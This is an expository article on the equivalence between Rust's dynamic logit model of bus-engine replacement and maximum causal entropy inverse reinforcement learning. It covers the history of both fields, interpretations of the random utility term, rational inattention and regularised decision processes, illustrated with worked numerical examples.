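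Real logs end after some number of months T, which leaves a term β^T V(s_T). This term is negligible for a ten-year log with β = 0.9. But Rust's bus logs average about 78 months and β is 0.9999, so the observed months account for less than 1 per cent of the total discounted weight. An analyst with such data would have to compare the observed counts with predictions for the same months, not for an infinite future. Gleave and Toyer avoid the problem by assuming a fixed final period and a policy that can change as that period approaches.

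Random transitions add another term:

Σ β^t log π(a_t|s_t) = Σ β^t r(s_t,a_t) − V(s_0) − Σ β^{t+1} ( V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})|s_t,a_t] )

The last sum measures how much better or worse each new state was than expected. It averages zero if the model has the right transition law, so the match with feature counts holds in expectation but, as Gleave and Toyer warn, not exactly in a finite sample.

Suppose a good engine, if kept, has a one-half probability of wearing out by the next month. Among 100 owners who keep good engines, the model predicts that 50 will have worn engines next month and that 60 per cent of those, or 30, will keep them. By chance, only 40 engines wear out, and 24 owners keep them. Since 24 is 60 per cent of 40, maximizing the likelihood of these choices leaves the weights unchanged. Feature matching compares 24 with 30 and lowers the weight on keeping a worn engine, so it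 wrongly attributes a chance shortfall in worn engines to the owners' preferences. This error shrinks as the sample grows.

### The likelihood that economists maximise

Rust's likelihood multiplies the choice probabilities of all months without discount weights. With deterministic transitions, adding up the log-probabilities for months 0 to T − 1 gives

Σ log π(a_t|s_t) = Σ r(s_t,a_t) − V(s_0) + βV(s_T) − (1 − β) Σ V(s_t)

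where the last sum runs over months 1 to T − 1. The values no longer cancel when β is below 1, and because they depend on θ, they affect the estimate.

Rawat and Rust state that the gradient of this unweighted likelihood is the difference in discounted feature counts, and conclude that the entropy and likelihood approaches are equivalent. The algebra gives that gradient only for the weighted likelihood.

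Maximising the ordinary likelihood and matching discounted feature counts give different estimates in the engine example if the analyst wrongly omits the cost of running a worn engine and uses replacement as the only feature. The model then implies the same replacement probability in both states, exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ)). In very long logs from the owners in the σ = 1 example, replacements occur in 33.9 per cent of months. The ordinary likelihood is highest when the model's probability equals that share, at θ ≈ −0.67. Matching the discounted count requires a probability of 32.7 per cent, at θ ≈ −0.72, because discounting gives more weight to the early months, when more engines are good. At θ ≈ −0.67, the gradient of the ordinary likelihood is zero, but the observed discounted count of 3.27 is 0.12 below the predicted count of 3.39.

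Once the analyst restores the missing feature, both methods recover −1 and −2 from enough data. At the true weights, each month's contribution to the likelihood's gradient averages zero given that month's state, so neither equal weights nor discount weights bias the result. One very long log is enough for the ordinary likelihood, but discounted matching needs many logs because later months count for almost nothing. At β = 0.9, the first seven months carry more than half of the weight. If all months are about equally informative, the analyst learns no more from one log, however long, than from 19 equally weighted months.

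The discount weights matter more if preferences or prices change. Suppose replacement unexpectedly became more expensive after the first year of a ten-year log, and the analyst fitted one set of parameters to all ten years. The discounted estimate would put 72 per cent of its weight on the first year, compared with 10 per cent for the ordinary likelihood. With Rust's β of 0.9999, discounting would barely change the likelihood, because the weight falls only from 1 to about 0.992 over 78 months.

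Machine-learning methods can also weight all periods equally. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) defines causal entropy as a long-run average per period and matches long-run feature statistics, for large populations of interacting agents. For a single agent with that objective, the values in an unweighted log-likelihood cancel except at the start and end of the logged data, so equal weighting and feature matching agree when the log is long.

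### Four estimators in one class

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) places maximum causal entropy IRL and three econometric methods in one class of optimisation problems. Every method in the class maximises the expected log-probability of the observed actions under a policy that is a softmax over Q-values. Each Q-value is the value of taking an action now and following a continuation policy afterwards, including the entropy bonus. The methods differ in the continuation policy they use.

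| Method | Continuation policy |
|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | The optimal softmax policy for the current weights |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | The optimal softmax policy for the current weights |
| Conditional choice probability | Choice frequencies estimated from the log |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood | Those frequencies at first, then the policy fitted in the previous round |

Sanghvi and colleagues conclude that nested fixed point and maximum causal entropy IRL are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features. In their appendix, they include the weights β^t in the nested fixed point objective, derive the difference in discounted feature counts, and then set β to 1 so that both methods use the same discounting. This derivation confirms the identity for the weighted likelihood, but it does not cover Rust's unweighted likelihood with β below 1.

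They also compared the methods on simulated tasks. In Obstacleworld, three features (path, obstacle and goal) described every state. Maximum causal entropy IRL did well with few demonstrations, while the choice-probability and pseudo-likelihood methods did poorly until they had more. The entropy method uses only the feature counts from the data, and a few trajectories are enough to estimate three of them. The other two methods also need a good estimate of behaviour in each state.

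That advantage disappeared in MountainCar, which they divided into 10,000 states, each with its own feature. All the methods did poorly with little data and about equally well from around 400 trajectories. The methods also performed alike in Objectworld, a grid of coloured objects in which a neural network represented the reward.

The methods did differ in training time, shown here in seconds.

| Task | Causal entropy | Pseudo-likelihood | Choice probability |
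|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Objectworld, 16 × 16 grid, 4 colours | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32 grid, 4 colours | 472 | 30 | 11 |
| Objectworld, 64 × 64 grid, 4 colours | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

On the largest grid, the choice-probability method was 103 times as fast as the entropy method, because it does not solve the decision problem again at every gradient step. Sanghvi and colleagues therefore recommend the two approximate methods when data are plentiful, and the entropy method when data are scarce but the feature counts are easy to estimate.

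The size of the speed-up may depend partly on the solver. Sanghvi and colleagues describe solving the soft Bellman equation by repeated substitution, which is slow when β is close to 1. Rawat and Rust describe an earlier comparison in economics where nested fixed point looked much slower than a rival for this reason, but became roughly as fast once researchers used Newton's method. Newton's method might reduce the speed differences here too, at least on the smaller grids, though the computation per step grows with the cube of the number of states.

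## How did two fields reach the same model separately?

Rust published the dynamic logit model in 1987, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published maximum causal entropy IRL in 2010. Later work credits a 2015 study with connecting the two. Both fields took the Markov decision process from Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard, who developed it in the 1950s and around 1960. Each field then worked out separately how to infer rewards when people in the same state make different choices.

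### Econometrics: from one choice to many

Daniel McFadden's 1973 work dealt with people who choose once, such as a commuter deciding between the car and the bus. In his random utility model, the payoff from each option has a part that the analyst can describe, such as the fare and the travel time, and a part that only the commuter knows. If the hidden parts are independent Gumbel draws, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula. The model does not include future payoffs, so it cannot describe an owner who replaces an engine today to have a good one next month.

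In the 1980s several economists built models of people who look ahead. Miller (1984) studied how workers choose occupations, and Pakes (1986) estimated the value of European patents by treating them as options. Rust's model was the closest to McFadden's. Each month the owner's decision has the same form as the commuter's, with the choice-specific value Q(s,a) in place of the immediate payoff. Rawat and Rust credit a second article by Rust, published in 1988, with deriving the recursion for these values. This recursion is the soft Bellman equation, which economists call the smoothed Bellman equation.

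Hotz and Miller (1993) then showed that analysts could calculate differences in value from observed choice frequencies without solving the recursion. Under the logit formula, the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities equals the difference between the two Q-values divided by σ. For the worn engine with σ = 1, log(0.591/0.409) is about 0.37, which is the gap between −5.27 and −5.64. By 1993 econometrics had the model, a likelihood for estimating it and an alternative to repeated solution that took less computation. The term "inverse reinforcement learning" was not yet in use.

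### Control theory and machine learning: from rules to demonstrations

The oldest of these inverse problems comes from control theory. In his 1964 article *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Rudolf Kalman started from a control rule and asked whether any cost function would make that rule optimal. For example, the rule might turn a ship's rudder in proportion to the ship's deviation from course. Kalman worked with linear systems and quadratic costs, so the ship's penalty would grow with the square of its deviation and of the rudder angle. His rules contained no randomness, so he did not need choice probabilities.

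Machine learning researchers took up the problem in the late 1990s. Russell (1998) posed it in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page contribution to a conference on computational learning theory. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* credits him with also seeing the main difficulty, which is that the problem is ill-posed because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

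Two years later, Ng and Russell supplied the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, of which there are many. In the engine example, never replacing is optimal whenever a replacement costs at least 1.9 times as much as a month with a worn engine. Never replacing is also optimal if every reward is zero, because all policies are then equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the demonstrated policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

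The next few papers each supplied a part of the entropy method. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy that matches the expert's discounted feature counts earns the same total reward as the expert, whatever the weights. A machine could then imitate the expert without knowing the true reward. But many policies can have the same counts, and the result gave no reason to prefer one of them.

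Ramachandran and Amir's (2007) Bayesian IRL puts a prior distribution on reward functions and updates it using the likelihood of the expert's actions. Rawat and Rust call it the first likelihood-based IRL method to use a softmax policy, but they point out that it takes its Q-values from the ordinary Bellman equation, not the soft one. The agent therefore makes random errors but plans as though it will make none in future. Rust had rejected this procedure as inconsistent twenty years earlier. With the engine's recorded costs and σ = 1, the agent would replace a worn engine 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 40.9 per cent in the dynamic logit model. For a good engine, the figures are 25.0 and 20.3 per cent.

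Ziebart and colleagues completed the model in two steps. In 2008 they kept Abbeel and Ng's feature counts as constraints and used entropy to choose among the policies that satisfied them, following a principle the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. That version agrees with the dynamic logit model only when transitions are deterministic. Their causal version removed this restriction in 2010, so the two fields have shared a model only since then.

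Ziebart moved away from margin methods for reasons similar to those that led Rust to add shocks. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues argued in 2010 that a margin method treats the demonstrated behavior as clearly better than the alternatives, whereas real demonstrations are noisy, sometimes poor, and influenced by things the features leave out. Rust had faced the same difficulty with his bus records, because the ordinary Markov decision process gave one action per state and the data contained several.

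That shared obstacle explains much of the convergence. Researchers in each field needed a policy that gave every action some probability, and a recursion that a computer could solve repeatedly. The Gumbel distribution appealed to economists partly because it gives closed formulas where a normal distribution would require numerical approximation. The entropy bonus gives the same formulas. Two groups extending the same decision model and looking for a tractable kind of randomness could easily arrive at the logit independently.

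The control theorists' later work fits this explanation. Mombaur and colleagues (2010) and Berret and colleagues (2011) adapted Kalman's problem to human movement. They solved the control problem in full for each candidate cost function, then adjusted the cost function to bring the solution closer to the observed movement. Rawat and Rust compare this procedure to Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, so researchers in a third field had arrived at the same nested loops. Rawat and Rust date the merger of the control tradition with IRL to 2016, when Finn, Levine and Abbeel published the guided cost learning method.

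### The herders of East Africa

The first published link between the econometric and machine-learning models came from a study of pastoralists in the dry regions of East Africa, who move their herds in search of water and grazing and face droughts and the loss of usable land. Ermon and colleagues wanted to know what makes one place more attractive to herders than another, so that governments could anticipate how they would respond to changes in climate, available resources or access rules. The researchers needed predictions for conditions that had not yet occurred, which is also why economists use structural estimation.

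Ermon and colleagues combined three years of records of pastoralists' movements in Ethiopia with satellite and survey data. They treated the herders as agents who choose where to go next, and inferred the rewards behind those choices. They described the task as an IRL problem and took their model from econometrics. Because the data set was large, they also developed a faster learning algorithm, called SPL-GD. They reported that their approach modelled the movements accurately and did considerably better than the alternatives they tried. These results are evidence about movements under the recorded conditions, but they do not test the predictions about new policies or a new climate that motivated the study.

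They showed theoretically that dynamic discrete choice models generalise maximum entropy IRL, since they also allow shocks that are not Gumbel. This is compatible with the equivalence theorem, which covers only dynamic discrete choice models with Gumbel shocks.

The team's composition probably helped. Ermon and ten colleagues came from institutions including Stanford, Cornell, the University of Sydney, the International Livestock Research Institute and the research service of the US Department of Agriculture. One of them, Christopher Barrett of Cornell, is a development economist, so an economist co-wrote the first paper to make the connection, although it appeared at an artificial intelligence conference.

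### How the news spread

Sharma, Kitani and Groeger made the connection again in 2017, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*. They wrote that the two fields had developed in parallel, and they identified Rust's recursion with Theorem 6.8 of Ziebart's doctoral thesis. They wanted to bring Hotz and Miller's estimator into robotics. Of the 23 works in their reference list, ten come from econometrics, including both of Rust's articles, but the list omits the study of the herders. They may have found the connection through personal contact, since Sharma and Kitani worked at Carnegie Mellon, where Ziebart had written his thesis, and Kitani had published with Ziebart in 2012.

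The connection did not immediately become common knowledge. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) opens by listing artificial intelligence, psychology, control theory and machine learning as the communities that IRL had attracted, but not economics. The list is weak evidence of what Arora and Doshi knew, but it suggests which fields they expected to be working on the problem.

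In 2020, two articles by economists compared structural econometrics with machine learning in general, a wider subject than the equivalence between dynamic logit models and maximum causal entropy IRL. Igami's *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* compared the game-playing programs Deep Blue, Bonanza and AlphaGo with econometric models. *Machine Learning and Structural Econometrics*, by Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, set out the contrasts and possible exchanges between the fields.

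By 2022 some researchers were treating the equivalence as background. In its preliminary section, *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) reviews the dynamic discrete choice model and entropy-regularised IRL and notes that they are formally equivalent before presenting its own algorithm.

Researchers were still rediscovering the model in 2021, when Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues released *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility*, the preprint of an article they published in 2024. They modelled the routes of vehicles detected by road sensors, assuming that a driver chooses each next location to maximise expected total reward on the way to a destination. They noted that earlier IRL applications had made the reward a deterministic function of observable features, and they presented their own combination of IRL with random utility theory as new.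 Rawat and Rust observe that the team's softmax policy, derived from Gumbel shocks, is a rediscovery of the dynamic discrete choice approach. One article cannot show how common such ignorance was, but in this case a research team went from preprint to publication without dropping its claim to novelty in light of the earlier work.

Rawat and Rust's article, published in August 2026 in an Oxford encyclopedia of economics and finance, seems to be the first survey devoted to both literatures. It came sixteen years after the causal entropy paper and eleven years after the study of the herders. Its reference list does not include that study or the two economics articles of 2020.

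### What the citations can prove

The last of these omissions shows why missing citations are weak evidence that researchers didn't know of a paper. Rust co-wrote one of the missing articles, so he obviously knew of it. A paper may be missing from a reference list because of a word limit, a narrow topic or forgetfulness, so counting missing citations tends to make the fields seem less aware of each other than they were.

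The same caution applies to the founders of IRL. Rawat and Rust write of "independent origins", and Sharma, Kitani and Groeger of parallel development, but neither account traces who had read whom. Both rely on the difference between the derivations. Rust derived the recursion from an agent who maximises payoffs that include hidden shocks, and Ziebart derived it from information theory. This difference supports independent derivation, but it does not establish that Russell, Ng or Ziebart had never heard of structural estimation, since a researcher can know of a neighbouring literature, and even cite it, without using its methods.

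### Why the fields stayed apart

The differences between the fields are well documented, but their effect on who read whom is inferred, and there is some reason to doubt each of the usual explanations.

The most common explanation is that researchers in the two fields had different aims. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger write that roboticists aim to reproduce expert behaviour, while economists aim to understand human decisions. Rawat and Rust trace the economists' aim to work at the Cowles Foundation in the 1940s and to Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a model of preferences predicts the effects of a new policy better than a summary of past behaviour does. Roboticists had little reason to read research on policies such as tax reform. Yet the aims overlapped at the beginning. Ng and Russell gave two motives for their work, and one could also have been an economist's: to find the reward that a natural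 system, such as a person or an animal, is maximising.

The two fields also published in different places. McFadden's successors published mainly in economics journals such as *Econometrica* and the *Review of Economic Studies*, while the IRL papers appeared at computer science conferences. But Rust's 1988 article, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, appeared in the *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization*. Both the title and the journal would have looked familiar to an engineer.

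Vocabulary seems a more likely barrier. Someone who searched for "inverse reinforcement learning" would not have found articles on "structural estimation" or "conditional choice probabilities", and the reverse search would have failed as well. The derivations also differed, so readers would not have guessed from an entropy bonus that economists had been adding hidden payoffs to the same problem, or from a Gumbel shock that they should look in information theory. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues do not fit this second explanation well, because they started from hidden payoffs and the economists' theory of a single choice. According to Rawat and Rust, they still reinvented the dynamic version of that theory, which economists had been using for more than thirty years under another name.

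## What does the random term stand for?

Researchers can use the same logit formula and still disagree about why an owner replaces a worn engine in some months and keeps it in others. For Rust, the random term is a state variable that the owner sees and the analyst does not, such as whether the service bays are full. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) study agents who also see things the analyst does not in *Dynamic Random Utility*.

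The shock may also represent a passing taste. A driver who normally takes the motorway may prefer the coast road one morning, and traffic and weather data won't explain the choice. The mathematics is the same as for hidden information, but collecting more data is less likely to shrink the shock.

Other researchers attribute the randomness to the agent's own limits. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assumes an expert who tries to maximise reward and sometimes fails. In other models the agent could avoid errors, but it takes effort to learn the payoffs or to carry out an intended action reliably.

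Some people may also randomise on purpose. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) cites earlier work on people who are unsure of the payoffs and dislike that uncertainty. They can hedge by randomising over actions, and may then behave as if they were maximising expected payoff plus entropy.

### Why would anyone value entropy?

Rawat and Rust object that people have no evident reason to care about the entropy of their own policy. An engine's owner, for example, gains from replacing it at the right time but not from being unpredictable about it. This objection does not apply to the hidden-payoff account, where the entropy term is only the average payoff from the shocks.

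Rawat and Rust also mention a possible reply, from Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). Their decision maker starts with beliefs about what each action pays and can study the actions before choosing. Study costs λ for each unit by which it is expected to reduce the entropy of those beliefs, which is roughly a charge per yes-or-no question. If the actions turn out to pay v(a), the best strategy chooses action a with probability

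q(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ q(a′) exp(v(a′)/λ)

where q(a) is how often the person chooses a on average, over everything the payoffs might have been. If the actions look alike beforehand, every q(a) is the same and the formula becomes the plain logit, with λ in place of σ. Matějka and McKay point out that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for shocks to follow a Gumbel distribution. Their derivation doesn't need one.

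It also explains where an entropy bonus could come from. The cost of study equals λ times the entropy of q, minus λ times the average entropy of the choice probabilities given the payoffs. Subtracting this cost from the payoff therefore adds a bonus for the entropy of those probabilities, as in the machine-learning objective, and a penalty for the entropy of q. The bonus arises because choices that respond less closely to the payoffs take less study, not because the person likes randomness.

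Rawat and Rust note that this is a model of a single choice, and that a sequential version would have to include the person's changing beliefs in the state. Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2016), in *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, had already solved a general class of such problems. They replaced each problem with an equivalent one in which the agent sees the state but is penalised for departing from a default rule, and then optimised the default rule. The agent in the equivalent problem has nothing to learn, so for any given default rule, the effect of today's study on tomorrow's beliefs no longer has to be considered.

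The solution is dynamic logit with log q(a) added to the reward of each action, where q(a) is now the average frequency of a after a given history of actions and free information. Steiner and colleagues call this term a predisposition. It penalizes actions that the agent seldom takes. The information-cost reply therefore extends to sequences of choices, but it leads to the plain dynamic logit model only if the predispositions are equal.

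### One log, different forecasts

Even an experiment that changes prices or transitions cannot separate hidden payoffs from a taste for entropy, because the equivalence theorem holds for every reward function and transition law. The information-cost model can fit a log from a single environment equally well, since an analyst who ignores predispositions will estimate the reward and the extra cost together as one reward. But the extra cost changes when the price does, so an experiment that changes prices could distinguish this model from the other two.

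A one-month version of the engine problem illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose an engine is equally likely to be sound or failing, and the owner has to inspect it to find out. Keeping it costs 0 if it is sound and 2 if it is failing, replacing it costs 1, and λ is 1. The owner replaces half of all engines, so the two predispositions are equal and a logit analyst recovers the true costs. The replacement cost then rises to 1.2.

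| Share of engines replaced | Cost 1 | Cost 1.2, logit forecast | Cost 1.2, costly inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 73% | 69% | 50% |
| Sound | 27% | 23% | 12% |
| All | 50% | 46% | 31% |

The more expensive engine discourages the owner from both buying and inspecting, so demand falls much further than the logit analyst expects. Steiner and colleagues argue that, if gathering information matters, Rust's method would therefore underestimate how much demand responds to price. The bias may be small for Zurcher, who had monthly odometer readings, but it could be large where checking the state takes real effort. They make a similar point about Kennan and Walker's 2011 migration study, which found surprisingly high moving costs. People seldom move, so part of the estimated cost may be the extra cost of a rarely chosen action, and a subsidy for moving would then have a larger effect than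 the study predicted.

An analyst who accepts the information-cost model can correct for this by reading q(a) directly from how often each action follows each history of actions, subtracting log q(a) from the estimated reward, and recomputing the predispositions for the new price.

### Errors and the Boltzmann rule

For each candidate reward, Ramachandran and Amir compute the ordinary optimal Q-values and give each action a probability proportional to exp(αQ(s,a)), known as the Boltzmann rule. The parameter α measures confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, so 1/α corresponds to σ. They then use a random walk over reward functions to sample from the posterior, the distribution of rewards given the logged behavior.

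In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's. The demonstrators had either not finished learning the task or planned only a limited number of steps ahead, so their errors were not Boltzmann errors. However, the published formula mistakenly treats a normalising term as constant when it depends on the reward. Without that term, adding the same amount to every reward makes any log look more probable.

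An expert of this kind plans as if it will make no later errors, so the same rewards lead to different behaviour than in dynamic logit. An analyst may not notice the difference in data from a single environment. When the Boltzmann rule is fitted to the dynamic logit owner's choices, it reproduces both replacement frequencies exactly if the analyst sets the replacement cost at 2.27 instead of 2. But if a subsidy then lowers the cost by 1, the fitted rule wrongly predicts that the owner will replace 58 per cent of worn engines, instead of 61 per cent.

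### What the choice is worth

Suppose two actions are worth 0 each and σ = 1. If the shocks are real payoffs, having both actions available is worth log 2, about 0.69, because the agent picks the action with the larger shock. If the randomness is error, having both is worth 0, because the agent gets 0 whichever it picks.

Over many months, this difference can reverse a judgement about policy. Suppose a regulator bans engine replacement, so that the owner of a worn engine must pay 1 a month for ever, which has a value of −10. The table compares this with the value of the owner's present behaviour, assuming the recorded costs of 1 and 2 are correct.

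| Source of the randomness | Value of a worn engine now | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden payoffs | −4.74 | Loss of 5.26 |
| Errors | −10.97 | Gain of 0.97 |
| Effort needed to choose carefully | −11.67 | Gain of 1.67 |

In the last row, choosing at even odds takes the owner no effort, and the effort required grows as the choice probabilities move away from an even split. This effort lowers the value of a worn engine by a further 0.70 compared with the row above. The replacement frequencies are the same in all three rows, so the regulator could not learn from data of this kind, however much they collected, whether the ban helps or harms the owner.

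Economists who report the gains from a policy in a dynamic logit model usually include the value of the shocks. This is right if the shocks stand for things like service bays being full. But if some of them stand for oversights, the reported value of having more options is too high.

### Duplicates and larger menus

Suppose a second supplier offers the same engine with the same installation at the same price. The dynamic logit model gives the new offer its own independent shock. With σ = 1, the owner now replaces 55 per cent of worn engines each month instead of 41 per cent, and 31 per cent of good engines instead of 20 per cent. The value of a worn engine rises from −4.74 to −1.98, so the owner would give up 2.76 for access to the second supplier, which is more than the engine costs.

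In a single choice, duplicating an action that the agent chooses with probability p raises the value of the menu by σ log(1 + p), which is at most σ log 2. The gain from a second engine offer is larger because the owner benefits from it every month. Gerard Debreu criticised the logit model in 1960 for its treatment of duplicates. Full bays affect both offers, whoever supplies the engine, so the two offers should share most of their shock. Econometricians can allow for this with correlated shocks. Routes that overlap on a road map raise the same problem. In Matějka and McKay's model, the problem does not arise because the decision maker knows beforehand that the two offers are identical and ignores one of them.

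Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that the taste for larger menus is built into the dynamic logit model. Adding any action, however bad, raises the value of a menu, because it brings one more chance of a good shock and the agent can always decline it. They add a parameter κ, which they call choice aversion. With σ = 1, a menu of n actions is worth

log Σ exp(Q(a)) − κ log n

The ordinary model has κ = 0. At κ = 1, the costly-effort case in the table above, the agent is indifferent to adding an equally good duplicate to a single option, and wants to add a new action to a menu of n only if it would be chosen with probability greater than 1/(n + 1). At higher values of κ, this threshold is higher.

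They illustrate this with a school leaver who can go to college, which leads to a choice of two jobs, or start work, which leads to one. Suppose college and work are equally pleasant and all the jobs are equally good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the school leaver in the ordinary model chooses college 65 per cent of the time, purely because it leads to two jobs instead of one. The figure is 50 per cent at κ = 1 and 35 per cent at κ = 2.

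κ also affects when people want to decide. In the ordinary model, the agent receives the shocks when choosing, even if the consequences come much later. Choosing now between two equally good holidays for next summer brings an immediate benefit of 0.69, so an impatient agent prefers to choose early. An agent with κ of 1 or more finds choosing unpleasant and puts it off. Fudenberg and Strzalecki suggest that if people typically postpone decisions, this is another reason to allow κ above zero.

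Their generalisation changes the value of a menu, but choices within the menu still follow plain logit, so it doesn't resolve Debreu's objection. With the second supplier present, the owner would still replace 55 per cent of worn engines whatever the value of κ. Both states offer the same number of actions, so κ lowers every Q-value by the same amount and doesn't affect behaviour. An analyst therefore couldn't estimate κ from the engine log.

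### Should a machine copy the randomness?

Ramachandran and Amir prove that a machine that is unsure of the expert's reward does best, on average, by following the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. That policy does not reproduce the expert's errors. In the engine example, the machine would never replace the engine, which gives a worn engine a value of −10, compared with −10.97 if the machine copied how often the owner replaces it.

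If the shocks are real, the owner's behaviour is worth −4.74 because the owner replaces the engine in months when the shocks favour it. A machine that copies only the owner's replacement frequencies, by tossing a weighted coin, replaces it regardless of the shocks, so its shocks average zero and its policy is again worth −10.97. Copying the frequencies alone is therefore the worse policy on either reading. The machine needs the information the owner acts on, such as a record of whether the bays are full. Without that information in the machine, the owner may be better off deciding when to replace the engine.

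There are exceptions. A machine that is still learning may need to try actions that look worse, and a person who deliberately mixes actions as a hedge may want the machine to do the same.

### Evidence that could separate the readings

Repeated choices by the same person can help show what the random term stands for, because lasting tastes or circumstances make past choices informative about later ones, whereas independent errors do not. Frick and colleagues show that the hidden-payoff theory restricts how choices in different periods can be related, even if hidden payoffs can evolve in any way. Data that violated these restrictions would be evidence against hidden payoffs in general, not just against independent Gumbel shocks.

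Dependence on past actions does not by itself establish lasting tastes, because it also arises when acquiring information takes effort. In a two-period example from Steiner and colleagues, an agent tries to match its action to a state that may change between periods. If the probability of a change is below about 0.16, the agent studies the state once and then repeats its first action, so its accuracy falls in the second period. An agent who received fresh information in both periods without effort would become more accurate, so tracking accuracy over time could help to distinguish the two agents.

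Adding an option to the menu gives a sharper test. If hidden payoffs explain the choices, a new option can't make an existing one more popular. Matějka and McKay show that it can when information is costly. Suppose A pays 0.5 for certain, and B pays 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. With λ = 0.5, finding out what B pays isn't worth the cost, and the person always takes A. Now add C, which pays 10 when B pays nothing and loses 10 when B pays 1. The stakes are now high enough to make learning worthwhile, and when the person learns that C would lose, B is the best option left, so B's share of choices rises from zero to about 25 per cent.

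The test has little power unless the menu or people's beliefs vary. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, allow for other measures of the cost of information. They show that for any one set of prior beliefs, the resulting choice probabilities can match those of any model in which hidden shocks add to the payoffs. An experimenter would therefore have to change people's prior beliefs and check whether they choose differently when the actual payoffs are the same.

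Subscription choices could provide evidence about κ. In an example from Fudenberg and Strzalecki, a reader can subscribe to a magazine or decide on each issue separately, at the same price. If readers without a subscription skip 20 per cent of issues, the ordinary model predicts that most people will choose to decide issue by issue. If most people subscribe instead, κ must be above 0.32. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no evidence on how common the different preferences about menus and timing are.

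Response times are mainly useful for testing the information account, since the dynamic logit model does not predict how long an owner deliberates within a month. Steiner and colleagues study an agent who can process only a limited amount of information per period and is penalized for delay. Over a range of delay penalties, early and late decisions are equally accurate, and delays are longest at intermediate processing capacity, not the lowest. Testing this requires a log that records times and some measure of whether each decision was correct.

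People's own explanations of their choices can also help show what the random term stands for. A workshop diary entry such as "no bay free until Thursday" points to a payoff the analyst did not observe, while "forgot to check" points to an error. Explanations given afterwards may be rationalisations, but the analyst can check the one about full bays against behaviour. If full bays account for the shocks, adding bay occupancy to the state should make the timing of replacements noticeably easier to predict.

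## Does the correspondence need Gumbel shocks?

The proof that hidden shocks and an entropy bonus lead to the same behaviour assumed Gumbel shocks, but most of it works without that assumption. Any distribution of shocks that add to the reward has a matching bonus that gives the same choices and values. For Gumbel shocks, that bonus is the Shannon entropy used so far. With three or more actions, however, some bonuses match no distribution of shocks.

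### A bonus for every shock distribution

Consider one state, and write Q(a) for the value of action a there. The surplus function is the average of the largest total:

W(Q) = E[ max over a of ( Q(a) + ε(a) ) ]

For Gumbel shocks, W is the log-sum-exp. Few other distributions give a closed formula, but W is always convex, because it is an average of maximums. Its slope with respect to Q(a) is the probability of choosing a. Economists call this result the Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem. If Q(a) rises by a tiny amount, the largest total rises by that amount in months when a is chosen and stays the same in other months. Its average, W, therefore rises by that amount times the probability of choosing a. Ties have probability zero if the shocks have a continuous joint distribution.

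The bonus comes from the convex conjugate of W, defined as

W*(q) = max over Q of [ Σ q(a) Q(a) − W(Q) ]

where q is a set of choice probabilities. The general result for one state is then

W(Q) = max over q of [ Σ q(a) Q(a) − W*(q) ]

The left side is the value to an agent with hidden shocks, and the right side is the value to an agent who picks probabilities and receives the bonus −W*(q). By the definition of W*, the expression in the second pair of brackets cannot exceed W(Q). It equals W(Q) when q is the vector of slopes of W at Q, because the concave function that defines W*(q) then has zero slope at Q and reaches its maximum there. By the Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem, those slopes are the first agent's choice probabilities, so both agents choose with the same probabilities.

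The bonus −W*(q) is still the average shock to the chosen action. Fosgerau and colleagues, who build their information costs from the same conjugate, show that it equals Σ q(a) E[ε(a) | a chosen]. For Gumbel shocks, this is σ times Shannon entropy, as in the earlier proof.

The result extends to many periods if W replaces the log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equation. Raising any Q never lowers W, and adding a constant to every Q adds the same constant to W, so the earlier argument that the equation has only one solution still works, and both agents have the same Q in every state. The shocks must still add to the reward and give no information about later periods, but they may be correlated across actions and have different distributions in different states. A decision process with a bonus of this kind is called a regularised decision process, and the bonus is its regulariser.

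The result for a single choice came from game theory. In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) studied players who receive random shocks to their payoffs and respond to the average of their opponents' past moves. They showed that a bonus can replace the shocks, which helped them prove that play converges in several classes of games. The replacement works for any shocks that have a positive density everywhere and give smooth choice probabilities.

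### Two suppliers with similar shocks

The nested logit model uses correlated shocks, and it still has closed formulas. It belongs to a family called generalised extreme value models, which also includes the ordinary logit. The analyst sorts the actions into groups, called nests, and gives each nest g a parameter ζ between 0 and 1. Within a nest, the shocks of any two actions have correlation 1 − ζ². With mean-zero shocks and σ = 1, the surplus function is

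W(Q) = log Σ ( Σ exp(Q(a)/ζ) )^ζ

where the outer sum runs over nests and the inner sum over the actions in each nest. The matching bonus, from Fosgerau and colleagues' formula, is

−Σ ζ q(a) log q(a) − Σ (1 − ζ) q(a) log q(g)

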